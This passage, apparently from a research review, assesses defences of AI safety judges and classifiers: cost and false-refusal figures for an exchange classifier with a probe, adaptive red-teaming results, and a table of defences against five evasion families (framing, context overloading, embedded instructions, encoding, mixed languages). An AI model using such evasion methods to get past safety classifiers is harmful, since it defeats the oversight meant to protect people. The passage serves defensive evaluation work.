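The paper's headline figure, a 40-fold cost saving, compares the final system with the exchange classifier. The saving over the previous system is about 29-fold. The probe accounts for only part of the 40-fold saving. Newer models, better software and the two-stage design had already cut the exchange classifier's cost by a factor of 5.4, and adding the probe cut it by a further factor of eight.

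The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, which ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 to evaluate it. The rate was slightly higher than for the two versions that use more compute. Some flagged queries may have been real attacks, so the false alarm rate may be lower. The previous design refused only 0.073% in this comparison, so the improvement looks smaller here than when measured against the increase of 0.38 percentage points in the 2025 paper.

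Red-teamers who could adapt their attacks as they went found one high-risk vulnerability in the final system. This is a much harder test than replaying stored attacks, but it covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An operator who wants similar protection for other subjects would need new training data and new tests.

### Coverage of the five families

Few defences have test results for more than one or two families of evasion. Context overloading is the clearest gap. An operator could divide long documents into segments and judge each one, which should reduce dilution, but false alarms would accumulate. If a judge wrongly flags each harmless segment with an independent probability of 1%, it will flag about 26% of harmless documents with 30 segments. Splitting could also separate two passages that are harmful only together.

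Rahman and Kim's test is the clearest case of attackers who knew the defence in detail. Li and colleagues say they did not test such attackers. In the table, "untested" means that none of these studies reports a result for that family.

| Defence | Framing | Context overloading | Delimiters and embedded instructions | Encoding | Mixed languages | Attacker knew the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
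| Normalising text | Untested | Untested | Untested | Stopped anticipated forms only | Untested | Yes |
| Stricter or tuned prompt | Helped one safety judge | Untested | Varied by judge | Untested | Untested | No |
| Delimiters, warnings, repeated instructions | Untested | Untested | No benefit | Untested | Untested | No |
| Re-tokenisation | Untested | Untested | Large benefit, but harmed ordinary judging | Untested | Untested | No |
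| Separate detector | Untested | Untested | Large benefit, with false alarms in one test | Untested | Untested | No |
| Retraining | Helped with role-play | Untested | Helped against verdict-flipping strings | Helped with forms used in training | One automatic update failed | Unclear; one test used new strings |
| Committee | Untested | Untested | Helped quality judges | Untested | Untested | No |
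| Exchange classifier with probe | No separate result | No separate result | No separate result | No separate result | No separate result | Could adapt to the live system |
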